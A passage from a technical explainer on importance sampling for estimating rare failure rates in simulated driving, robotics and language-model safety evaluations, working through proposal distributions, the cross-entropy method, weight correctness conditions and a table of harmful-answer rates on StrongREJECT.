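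A failing run contributes its weight, μq*(x)/(r q_F(x)), and a safe run contributes zero. The mean square of the contributions is therefore r × (μ/r)² × (1 + χ²), or μ²(1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting μ², the square of the mean, and dividing by n gives the variance formula.

Yang and colleagues call the first part event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. Plain Monte Carlo has no dispersion, since every weight is 1, but its scarcity is severe. With μ = 10⁻⁶, it needs 100 million runs for a relative error of 10%. A proposal under which one run in ten fails, with failures in the right proportions, needs only 900. If the proportions are off and χ² is 10, the number rises to about 11,000, still far fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs. But a proposal under which half of all runs fail, with χ² at 1,000, needs about 200,000 runs for the same precision, even though it produces five times as many failures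 per run as the previous two.

Once failures make up a good share of the runs, making them more common gains little. At r = 0.5 the scarcity term is already down to 1. From then on, the evaluator should worry about which failures the proposal produces, particularly those that are fairly likely in ordinary use but rare under the proposal.

### Shifting a hazard parameter

The simplest way to build a proposal is to raise a parameter of the scenario generator that makes trouble more likely, such as the speed of the other cars. If the scenario consists of continuous variables, engineers often centre the proposal on the most probable scenario that fails. *HOLMES* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how often circuits fail, calls this point the failure center. Finding it is a hard search problem because the evaluator has few failing examples from which to locate the failure region.

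In Duffey's two-regime example, the system has a 2% chance of turning adverse at each of 20 steps. The aggressive policy, A, gains 1.2 per normal step, loses 2 per adverse step and incurs a one-time penalty of 10 when the system turns adverse. After k normal steps followed by 20 − k adverse ones, its total utility is 3.2k − 50, so it fails, by ending at or below the limit of −40, if k is at most 3. The cautious policy, B, gains 1 per normal step, also loses 2 per adverse step and has no penalty. Its total is 3k − 40, so it fails only if k is 0.

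Duffey does not apply importance sampling to the example, so the following figures are my own arithmetic, except for the simulated rates. The proposal distribution changes only the transition probability, raising it from 0.02 to 0.2. A run that turns adverse after k normal steps has probability 0.98ᵏ × 0.02 under the base distribution and 0.8ᵏ × 0.2 under the proposal, so its weight is 0.1 × 1.225ᵏ.

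| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact failure rate | 1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.0776 | 0.02 |
| Duffey's simulated rate (95% interval) | 0.07818 (0.07697–0.07916) | 0.02035 (0.01973–0.02089) |
| Failure rate under the proposal | 59% | 20% |
| Weights of failing runs | 0.100, 0.123, 0.150, 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Variance reduction against plain sampling | 15 times | 12 times |

Both exact rates lie inside Duffey's intervals, so his plain simulation works as it should. The weighted estimate for policy A would also average 0.0776, because 0.2 × 0.100 + 0.16 × 0.123 + 0.128 × 0.150 + 0.1024 × 0.184 equals that, apart from rounding. Estimating policy A's rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 1,190 plain runs but only 78 runs from the proposal.

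The gain comes from lower scarcity. For policy A, scarcity falls from 11.9 to 0.69, while dispersion rises only from zero to 0.09, because the proposal slightly favours early transitions over later ones. Policy B can fail in only one way, so all its failing runs have the same weight and dispersion is zero. Raising the transition probability much further would make the estimate for policy A worse. At 0.9, nearly every run fails, but the variance is about six times that of plain sampling.

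Under the proposal, a run that stays normal for all 20 steps has a weight of about 58. This doesn't matter here because such runs never fail and so contribute zero to the estimate. Large weights would matter if a policy failed only when the system turned adverse at the twentieth step. Each failing run would then have a weight of 4.7, and the proposal would give almost five times the variance of plain sampling. Whether a proposal is good therefore depends on the policy as well as the hazard.

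An evaluator who isn't sure where the failures lie should define the hazard broadly. Yang and colleagues make this argument about the signal that steers the search for a proposal. If the signal also favours some safe runs, the evaluator wastes those runs. But if it misses part of the failure region, failures there become rare under the proposal, and any that are sampled get huge weights.

### The cross-entropy method

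It is rarely obvious how far to shift a parameter, and a realistic simulator may have hundreds of them. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced, sets them automatically. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe it as a loop. The evaluator chooses a family of proposals with adjustable parameters and a score that says how close each run came to failure, and then repeats these steps:

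1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the base distribution, and compute their weights.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep the most dangerous fraction, such as 10%. These are the elite samples.
3. Use the score of the least dangerous elite run as an intermediate threshold. If more than 10% of the batch has already failed outright, use the real definition of failure.
4. Refit the parameters so that the weighted elite samples become as probable as possible under the new proposal.

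The method needs intermediate thresholds because the first batch will usually contain no real failures. Some runs in that batch come closer to failure than others, and a proposal that makes those runs common will produce a few that come closer still. After enough rounds, the threshold reaches the real definition of failure.

The two-regime example needs only two rounds. For policy A with large batches, the most dangerous tenth of ordinary runs gives an intermediate threshold of −34, which corresponds to a transition within the first six steps. Refitting to these runs raises the transition probability from 0.02 to about 0.29. In the second round, three quarters of the runs end at −40 or lower, so the real failure threshold of −40 can be used, and refitting with the weights gives 0.40. Further rounds don't change this value. The variance is then 22 times lower than with plain sampling, whereas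 the guess of 0.2 makes it 15 times lower.

The best constant probability is about 0.34, which would reduce the variance by a factor of 24. The method misses it slightly because it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal instead of the variance. This divergence is the average logarithm of q*(x)/q(x) over failures in their true proportions. The difference hardly matters here, but *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the divergence is finite and the error of the weighted estimate is infinite. The logarithm dampens the influence of rare, very large weights, which can dominate the variance. A proposal with a small divergence can therefore still give a useless estimate.

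The method also requires a graded score. If the transition probability in Duffey's example were one in a million, nearly every run would stay normal throughout and end with a utility of exactly 24. The lowest tenth would be no closer to failure than the rest, so refitting would not change the parameter. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues did not use the cross-entropy method. Their tests recorded only whether the humanoid fell, and falls were so rare that fitting a good proposal would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes.

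### Mixing proposals

A fitted proposal may neglect failures that nobody has seen yet. The standard safeguard is to draw a small share of runs, ε, from the base distribution and the rest from the fitted proposal q. The weight of every run is then

w(x) = p(x) / (εp(x) + (1 − ε)q(x)),

which can never exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10. If q makes some failing scenario a thousand times rarer than it is in ordinary use, a failure there would have a weight of 1,000 without the mixture and 9.9 with it. For a rare failure, the variance can never be more than about ten times that of plain sampling. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling.

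In the two-regime example, drawing 10% of the runs from the base distribution as a safeguard lowers the gain for policy A only from 15 times to 12.5 times. But the denominator of each weight must be the density of the whole mixture. If the evaluator uses only the density of the component that produced the run, runs from q can still have arbitrarily large weights.

Defensive mixing limits the damage to the estimate when q neglects a failure, but it does little to help find that failure. If a failure has probability 10⁻⁶ under the base distribution and q never produces it, an evaluation that draws 10,000 of its 100,000 runs from the base distribution has about a 1% chance of including it.

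When a failure can happen in several ways, it is better to give each way its own proposal. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) analyzes an event with four equally likely modes. A proposal built around one mode almost never reaches the other three, so the estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error. With a mixture of four proposals, one for each mode, the estimate stayed within 2% of the exact value at every sample size tested. The linear approximation that Glasserman and colleagues tried had the same defect as the single-mode proposal, because it covered only losses from rising prices.

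Corso and colleagues likewise fit several proposals. They weight each run by its base probability divided by the average of its probabilities under all the proposals. This provably gives a lower variance than dividing by its probability under only the proposal that produced it, but takes more computation, since the evaluator has to compute every run's probability under every proposal. Fitting several proposals also requires that the modes be known, or at least that the fitting procedure find them.

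### Changing the scenario step by step

When a system acts over many steps, the evaluator can adjust the disturbances at each step according to what has happened so far. This gives finer control over failures than changing a fixed parameter at the start of a run. Corso and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent that chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, from a known distribution. A proposal changes that distribution at each step, and the weight of the whole run is the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. The simulator responds to each disturbance in the same way under both distributions, so its response cancels out of the weight and the evaluator doesn't need a formula for it.

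If the simulator responds deterministically to each disturbance, the ideal proposal probability of a disturbance is its base probability times the probability of failure after it, divided by the probability of failure before it. For policy A in Duffey's example, this gives probabilities of turning adverse of 0.26, 0.34, 0.51 and 1 at the first four steps, which rise as the time left for a failure runs out. Every run then fails with the same weight, 0.0776, so the variance is zero. No constant transition probability can achieve this.

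Calculating these numbers required knowing the probability of failure from every state. In practice the evaluator has to learn it while testing. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, estimate this probability from each step of each run and use the estimate to update the proposal during the test. They also set a minimum for the proposal's probabilities to limit the weight at any one step.

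They tested the basic version in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava and the environment controlled the lava. The failure rate was about 4 in 1,000. Their estimate closely matched the one from plain Monte Carlo and settled after 552 episodes on average, against 19,306. The reduction in time steps was smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884, because the new method's episodes were longer. The test was modest, since plain Monte Carlo could still measure the failure rate easily.

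### Evidence from driving and robotics

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems. They simulated six cars on about 2 km of a Californian highway. One car ran the policy under test, and neural networks trained to imitate recorded human drivers controlled the other five. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The proposal could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights of the network that drove the other cars.

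For a policy that used lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, they compared 100,000 runs from the fitted proposal with plain runs. The estimates below are dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
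| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Judging by these standard errors, the proposal reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5 at the lowest threshold and 4.4 at the next, but did not reduce it at the highest. O'Kelly and colleagues report reductions by factors of 2 to 16 across the settings they tried. The gain is largest for the rarest events, as expected.

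These figures exclude the simulations used for fitting. For the lidar policy, fitting took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, or 500,000 runs, before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have been more precise at every threshold in the table. The case for the method depends on the second policy, which used camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. For that policy, O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had found for the lidar policy and needed only 20,000 runs for fitting. With 50,000 further runs, the variance was 4 to 8 times lower than with 50,000 plain runs at three of the four thresholds, and somewhat higher at the fourth.

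The cross-entropy estimates also tended to be low. For the camera policy, they were below the plain estimates at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 ± 31 dangerous runs per million (± one standard error), against a plain estimate of 432 ± 90. The same runs produced the estimates at all four thresholds, so a single chance error may have lowered them all. A proposal that undersampled some kinds of failure could also produce this pattern.

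The fitted proposal made such neglect possible. It made accidents more likely by boxing in the car under test and speeding up the cars behind it by 20%, but it also roughly halved the variance of the starting conditions relative to the base distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far the proposal could move, to keep the weights numerically stable and the other drivers realistic. The most concentrated distributions they allowed for the starting conditions still had much lower density at the edges than the base distribution, so a failure there would have had a very large weight.

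Uesato and colleagues built their proposal distribution from a network, trained on weaker versions of the policy, that predicts the failure probability f(x) for each starting condition x. To sample, they draw a starting condition from the base distribution and accept it with probability √f(x), repeating until they accept one. Rejecting a draw takes little compute because they run only the network until a condition is accepted, and then run the policy. The weight of each accepted run is proportional to 1/√f(x).

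Uesato and colleagues' proposal distribution needed 750 runs on a simulated driving task to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 11,000. The saving was 14-fold on this task and 34-fold on a humanoid task. These results are more convincing than a comparison of standard errors because the researchers measured the true rates separately, with 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, then repeated the evaluation many times and counted how often the estimate was off by more than a factor of three. A proposal that neglected an important kind of failure would have done badly on this test.

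Their method depends on weak and strong versions of a policy failing in related ways. If the finished policy fails in a new way, the network may give that failure a low probability, and the estimate will usually be too low. For the humanoid, they chose a network that predicts higher failure probabilities for starting conditions unlike any in its training data, which offers some protection. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

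More recent work from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a large but finite pool of short segments from recorded drives as the base distribution, and the evaluator chooses which ones to simulate. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues used a pool of 44,911 segments to estimate the rate of near-accidents. They fit a statistical model that predicts how close each segment comes to a collision, and how uncertain that prediction is. They then simulate segments that resemble many others in the pool but few of those already simulated. Some of the simulations use a less accurate simulator that needs less computation, and the model learns how much weight to give its results.

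They report finding ten times as many problems as with plain sampling or ordinary importance sampling. The variance of the rate estimate was 15 times lower than with plain sampling and 6 times lower than with importance sampling. Like the cross-entropy method, the model needs a graded measure of danger, here the time to collision. The results suggest that choosing scenarios partly for their novelty need not make the rate estimate worse, at least when the pool is finite and the evaluator can score every segment before simulating any.

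*Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Waymo procedure that over-samples hazards twice. It starts from a log that may cover tens of millions of miles. One machine-learning model gives each segment of the log a probability of being simulated, which is higher for segments likely to cause trouble, such as those on busy roads. Software then flags possible incidents in the simulated segments, and a second model gives each of these a probability of being reviewed by a person. Reviewers decide whether each incident is real and whether the simulation was realistic.

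Each confirmed incident has a weight of one divided by the product of the two probabilities. If a segment had a 1% chance of simulation and its incident a 20% chance of review, the incident counts as 500 incidents. The evaluator sets both probabilities, so the weights are exact, and poor model predictions only increase the variance. Waymo tunes the models to flag too many segments rather than too few, in line with the advice to define hazards broadly.

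If the flagging software misses a real incident, that incident has no chance of review, and weighting can't correct the estimate for its absence. Chen and colleagues assume that the software misses no incidents, but note that an evaluator can drop this assumption by also giving unflagged segments some chance of review.

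## Conditions under which likelihood-ratio weights give an unbiased estimate

A proposal distribution that makes failures common is useful only if the weights make the estimate unbiased for the failure rate under the base distribution. A short proof shows when they do.

The weighted estimate is the mean of n terms w(x)1_F(x), one for each run x drawn from the proposal. The expected value of one term is

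E_Q[w 1_F] = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × 1_F(x) = Σ p(x) 1_F(x) = P(F).

Both sums cover only the runs that the proposal can produce, those with q(x) > 0. The factor q(x) cancels and leaves the total base probability of the failing runs, provided the sum includes all of them. The mean of n terms has the same expected value as a single term, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. The proof doesn't require Q to resemble P, and for continuous scenarios, integrals replace the sums. Beck and Zuev give this proof for engineering systems, and Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives it for averages in general.

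### The proposal must reach every failure

In Duffey's two-regime example, policy A fails if the system turns adverse within the first four of its 20 steps. If the evaluator uses a proposal under which the system can turn adverse only in the first three steps, the weighted estimate for policy A averages 1 − 0.98³, or 0.0588, instead of 0.0776. The missing 0.0188 is the base probability of turning adverse at the fourth step, which weighting can't recover because the proposal never produces such a run.

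This error always makes the estimate too low, and more runs do not reduce it. The error also depends on the policy. Policy B fails only if the system turns adverse at the first step, so the same proposal gives an unbiased estimate for B.

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, describe the same problem in audits that rely on an older system's logs. If the new policy takes an action in a state where the old policy never took it, auditors cannot estimate from the logs what that action contributes to the new policy's performance, even if they collect more logs from the old policy. Li, Bi and Ding address this by adding a limited number of new runs aimed at the states and actions that the logs cover poorly.

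The proof requires q(x) > 0 only for failing runs, but the evaluator rarely knows in advance which runs will fail. Owen's "safe harbour" is to choose a proposal that can produce every run the base distribution can. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adopt this stricter requirement in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question by sampling from a less safe version of the model. One way they meet the requirement is to mix the original model's probabilities into the proposal at every token (a word or part of a word).

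Mixing the models at every token protects less against large weights than the defensive mixture of whole runs described above. If the original model has a 10% share at each token, the likelihood ratio of one token can't exceed 10, but the ratio for a 100-token answer could in principle reach 10¹⁰⁰. If the evaluator picks one model for the whole answer, the same 10% share limits every weight to 10.

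### Both probabilities must be known

Some scenario models give only relative probabilities. For example, a traffic model may score how plausible a scene is, with the scene's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. To get the probability, the evaluator must divide that exponential by the sum of the exponentials over all possible scenes, the *normalising constant*. If the evaluator leaves that constant out of p or q, the estimate is wrong by the same factor in every evaluation.

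Leaving the normalising constant out of the weights can bias the estimate by a large factor. When Uesato and colleagues accept starting conditions with probability √f(x), the constant is the average acceptance probability Z, and the correct weight is Z/√f(x). If they accept one draw in a hundred and use 1/√f(x) as the weight, the estimate is a hundred times too high. Z is easy to estimate from the share of draws accepted.

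Probabilities reported to many decimal places may still be wrong. Developers often generate a language model's text with one piece of software and recompute its probabilities with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Killian (2026) studies such cases in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the recorded proposal probabilities are consistently 0.1% too low per token, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is about 2.7 times too high.

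Killian finds that the mismatch behaves like a random shift in a token's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other tokens), and that the size of the shift hardly depends on the model's confidence. A shift of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1% and a probability of 0.01 by about 10%. Rare failures often contain improbable tokens, so their weights probably have the largest errors. The evaluator should therefore take q(x) from the software that generated the run and p(x) from the software that the product will use.

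### The weight must include every changed draw

Most runs consist of many random draws, such as the tokens of an answer or the movements of a pedestrian. If x₁, …, x_T are the draws in one run, the probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of the draws, each given what came before. The weight is therefore also a product:

w(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1)) / q(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1)).

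Draws that the evaluator left unchanged, such as a simulator's physics, cancel out of the likelihood ratio. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues use this in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* to evaluate one policy from runs made under another. Their weight contains only the two policies' probabilities for the actions taken. It remains correct when the policies observe only part of the situation, as long as the logs record the probability of each action taken.

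The weight should include a factor for every draw whose distribution the evaluator changed, even if nothing noteworthy happened at that step. Suppose the proposal raises the chance of turning adverse from 0.02 to 0.2 per step, and the evaluator includes only the factor for the step at which the system turns adverse. Every failing run then has a weight of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Since 59% of policy A's runs fail under the proposal, the estimate averages 0.059, about a quarter too low. It is too low because the weight omits the factor of 0.98/0.8 for each normal step, which is also less likely under the proposal.

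Such omissions are easier to make in larger systems. Owen notes that tracking weights is manageable for one source of randomness but can be awkward in a pipeline. For example, if an altered language model plays both the agent and the simulated user, the weight has to include the tokens of both. If the evaluator raises the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, the weight has to account for that too.

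The evaluator can, however, leave the factors for draws after the failure out of the weight. If an agent has irreversibly deleted a database by its fiftieth action, the rest of the run can't change the outcome. Given everything up to that point, the product of the later factors averages 1, as long as the proposal can still produce every continuation the base distribution can. Dropping those factors therefore keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance.

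Long products also cause numerical problems. The probability of a 1,000-token answer in which each token has probability 0.3 is about 10⁻⁵²³, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Evaluators avoid this by adding the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiating only the total. Small per-token differences accumulate too. If each token is 5% more likely under P than under Q, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 17,000.

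### Truncated decoding

Language model products often don't sample from all possible next tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines several common rules for which tokens to keep. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold. *Min-p* sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most probable token's, and *ε-sampling* keeps those above a fixed probability. Every other token has probability zero at that step.

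If the evaluator uses such a rule for the proposal and the product samples from all tokens, the proposal can't produce every run that the product can. The test may then be unable to produce a failure that begins with an unlikely token, even though the failure can occur in use. This matters especially for rare failures, because the rules are designed to remove unlikely tokens.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) discusses this problem in training language models and describes two remedies. The first is to sample from all tokens, as in its experiments. The second is to record which tokens the rule kept and apply the same restriction when computing probabilities under the target model. The second remedy changes the policy whose failure rate the estimate describes, so it is appropriate only if the product restricts its tokens in the same way.

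If the product does truncate, its base distribution gives zero probability to any answer containing an excluded token, so such an answer has a weight of zero even if it is harmful. The proposal only has to cover the tokens that the product keeps. Applying the same top-k setting to both doesn't guarantee that coverage, because the proposal may be a different model that ranks tokens differently.

The evaluator also has to use the probabilities after truncation. When a rule removes tokens, the probabilities of the remaining ones are scaled up so that they still add up to 1. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that, for top-k sampling, the full model's probability for a kept token divided by its probability after truncation equals the total probability of all the kept tokens under the full model. Suppose that total is 0.98 at every step and the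 evaluator uses the full model's probabilities for a truncated proposal. After 200 tokens, the calculated q(x) is too small by a factor of about 57, and the weight is too large by the same factor.

### Changing the proposal during the test

Evaluators often use early runs to improve the proposal. The estimate stays unbiased if they compute each run's weight using the proposal from which they drew that run. Given all earlier results, the next weighted term has expected value P(F), whichever proposal they picked, so the average of all the terms is unbiased.

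The bias comes from weighting old runs as if they came from a new proposal. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 runs of policy B from the base distribution and sees two failures, which gives the correct rate of 0.02. The evaluator then switches to a proposal that turns adverse with probability 0.5 at each step, so a failure has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Applying this weight to the two old failures would give an estimate of 0.0008 from the first 100 runs.

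Dividing by a run's average probability under several proposals, as described above, gives an unbiased estimate if evaluators fix the proposals, and the number of runs from each, in advance. If later proposals depend on earlier results, the weights of the early runs depend on those later proposals, and Owen notes that unbiased estimates are then hard to get.

The best way to combine estimates from several rounds is to weight each one in inverse proportion to its true variance, if that is known. Owen warns against using estimated variances instead because they tend to be correlated with the estimates. A round that misses the failures with large likelihood ratios has a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so it gets too much influence. A round with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so its inverse-variance weight is undefined.

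Owen recommends weighting round k's estimate in proportion to √k, a rule the evaluator can set before any runs. If the true variance of round k's estimate is proportional to 1/k^a, for some a between 0 and 1, the combined variance is at most 12.5% above that of the best combination with weights fixed beforehand. The simplest option is to use the early runs only to choose the proposal and to base the estimate on fresh runs. Angell and colleagues choose their proposal on a tenth of their questions and then keep it fixed for all the estimates.

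### Discarding runs and stopping early

The proof assumes that the evaluator counts every run. Discarding runs that crash the simulator or exceed its time limit can bias the estimate, because these problems may be more common in runs that would have failed. If 10% of would-be failures time out, compared with 1% of safe runs, dropping the timeouts makes the estimate of a rare failure rate about 9% too low. Discarding a run because its weight looks too large also biases the estimate downwards. Removing a run for a reason unrelated to its outcome or weight, such as a power cut, does not add bias.

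Using the results so far to decide when to stop can also bias the estimate, even in plain sampling, where every weight is 1. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs and reports zero if none fails, but otherwise makes 9,000 more and reports the failure rate over all 10,000. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the reported rate averages only 0.67 in a thousand. This happens because the evaluator accepts a first batch with no failures as final, but averages a batch that has failures with further runs.

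An evaluator who stops at the first failure, on run N, and reports 1/N overestimates the failure rate on average. The average estimate is about 6.9 times the true rate when the true rate is one in a thousand, and 13.8 times when it is one in a million. If the evaluator instead stops after a fixed number of failures m, with m at least 2, and N is the total number of runs, then (m − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate. When the runs come from a fixed proposal, the evaluator can apply the same correction by adding up the weights of the first m − 1 failures and dividing by N − 1.

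Stopping as soon as the estimated standard error looks small is especially risky with likelihood-ratio weights. The estimated standard error is often small because a rare failing run with a large weight hasn't appeared yet, and in that case the estimated failure rate is probably too low.

### Self-normalised weights

When a normalising constant is unknown, the evaluator can divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

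p̃ = Σ w(xᵢ) 1_F(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

Any constant factor in the weights cancels. The result is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is biased in finite samples, but it approaches the true rate as the number of runs grows. Statisticians call such an estimate *consistent*. *Importance Sampling*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, derives the bias by approximating the ratio near its expected value. For a failure rate, this gives a bias of approximately

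(P(F)/n) × (E_P[w] − E_P[w | F]),

or P(F)/n times the difference between the average weight of all base runs and that of failing ones. A proposal that favours hazards gives safe runs large weights, so the estimate tends to be too high. In the two-regime example with a transition probability of 0.2, the average weights are 39 and 0.14. With 1,000 runs, the self-normalised estimate for policy A is therefore about 4% too high on average.

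The loss of precision matters more. With ordinary weights, that proposal gives 15 times less variance than plain sampling, but with self-normalised weights it gives about 3.4 times more, because the few runs that stay normal throughout have weights of about 58 and make the denominator fluctuate. Owen shows that the best proposal for self-normalised weights produces failures in half the runs, and that even then the variance can't approach zero. Estimating the probability of a rare failure with a relative error of 10% takes at least 400 runs.

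Self-normalising also requires a proposal that can produce every run possible under the base distribution, including safe runs, because they all contribute to the denominator. With the proposal that can turn adverse only at the first three steps, the self-normalised estimate for policy B approaches 0.0275 instead of 0.02, although the ordinary estimate for B is unbiased. If a proposal produces only failures, the self-normalised estimate is always 1.

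### Estimated ratios

When the evaluator has samples from P and Q but no formula for one of them, a common solution is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. If the sets are equally large, the classifier's odds that a run came from P approximate p(x)/q(x).

If ŵ is an estimated weight, fixed before the test runs, the estimate averages

P(F) × E_P[ŵ/w | F].

Errors in the weights affect the estimate only on failing runs, where data is usually scarcest. If the failure rate is one in a million, a set of 100,000 base runs will probably contain no failures. The classifier then has to extrapolate the ratio for failures from runs that didn't fail, and if it estimates half the true ratio, the estimated failure rate is also half the true rate.

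Chandak and colleagues discuss logs in which humans made the decisions and nobody recorded the probability of each choice. The evaluator can estimate these probabilities from the data. If the logs include everything the humans based their decisions on, the resulting estimate is biased but consistent. Otherwise it is generally biased and inconsistent. For example, a safety driver may take over because a pedestrian looks distracted, while the log contains only the pedestrian's position. The evaluator then couldn't recover the right probabilities even from an unlimited number of logged drives.

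Li and colleagues avoid long products by estimating how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. The weight at each step is then a single ratio of visit frequencies. This method requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action. It also uses a score summed over steps, so the evaluator would have to express the failure as such a sum. If an action has never been tried in some state, the version for finitely many states initially assigns equal probability to every next state. Weights that depend on such actions therefore rest partly on this assumption.

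### Clipped weights

Large weights make estimates unstable, so researchers often replace every weight above a limit c with c. Killian shows that, in training, this kind of truncation replaces a potentially unlimited error term with a bounded one, at the cost of a bias that depends on how much of the weights it removes. In failure estimation, the direction of the bias is always the same:

E_Q[min(w, c) 1_F] = P(F) − E_Q[(w − c)⁺ 1_F],

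where (w − c)⁺ is the part of the weight above c. The clipped estimate therefore averages at most the true failure rate, which is the unsafe direction for a decision about release.

Clipping lowers the estimate most for failures that the proposal undersamples. In the earlier example, where the policy fails only if the system turns adverse at the twentieth step, each failing run had a weight of 4.7. Clipping at 1 lowers the average estimate from 0.0136 to 0.0029, so the results would look more stable but miss nearly four fifths of the risk.

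Clipped weights can still give valid lower or upper bounds, and Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work that uses them this way. A lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the failure rate. For an upper bound, the evaluator can clip the weights of the safe runs, which makes the estimated probability of safety too low on average, and subtract the result from 1. This upper bound can be loose, because a proposal aimed at hazards produces few ordinary safe runs, and these have the largest weights. In the two-regime example, clipping them at 10 gives an average upper bound of 0.63 for policy A, whose true failure rate is 0.0776.

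### When no ratio exists

An optimiser that searches for failures usually outputs scenarios without q(x), the probability that the search would find scenario x. Computing q(x) would require summing the probabilities of every path the search might have taken to x. The search also selects scenarios by their results and may be unable to reach some failures. The evaluator can still use these scenarios to build a proposal with a known density, for example by adding random variation to them and mixing in the base distribution. Fresh runs from that proposal have proper weights if p(x) is also known. The cross-entropy method works this way, since its search ends with a distribution and not just a list of failures.

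Red-teamers can't supply q(x) either, because they don't know how likely they were to write a particular prompt. The probability p(x) that a real user would send exactly the same text is just as hard to determine. The evaluator can instead fix the prompt and estimate how often the model fails on it, using the probabilities of its answers under both the original model and an altered version. This requires access to those probabilities, and some commercial services return only text. To turn failure rates on individual prompts into a rate for the product, the evaluator also needs to know how often users send each kind of prompt.

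The evaluator may have only a log of real traffic, which is a sample from the deployment distribution P but doesn't provide a formula for p(x). The evaluator can still treat the log as a finite pool with known selection probabilities, as Waymo does, but the estimate won't account for failures absent from the pool.

An unreleased product has no such log, and its users may behave differently from those of an older product. The evaluator can assume a distribution, state it in the report and compute weights for it, but the estimate is unbiased only for that distribution.

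## Estimating rare failures of language models and agents

A language model's failure may be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model seldom gives a harmful answer even to an input that can trigger one. Most products draw each token at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. If Q(c) is the probability of failure on input c, the overall failure rate is its average over the inputs that users send:

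p = E_c[Q(c)].

A failure rate of one in a million may mean that one input in a million always causes a failure, or that every input causes a failure in one of a million answers. Plain Monte Carlo, with one answer to each of n randomly drawn inputs, is unbiased in both cases, but a faster method has to sample the rare inputs more often in the first case and the rare answers more often in the second. Sampling more answers to ordinary inputs won't reveal a failure that depends on an unusual input, and searching for unusual inputs won't help if all inputs are equally risky.

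Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss if it takes only one answer per request. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and did not disguise them with jailbreaks. Five models each gave one "greedy" answer to each request, choosing the most likely token at every step, and 10,000 answers with tokens drawn at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

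| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74.0%, but the 74.0% is the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. A question with a failure probability of one in 10,000 per answer has a 63% chance of being counted, as does a question with only harmless answers if the judge wrongly flags answers at the same rate. Part of the rise may also come from drawing tokens at random, which makes the model a different policy from the greedy one. Still, the number of answers per question can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions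 than Qwen2.5-7B when each question had few answers, but to more questions after 1,000 answers each.

### Rare inputs

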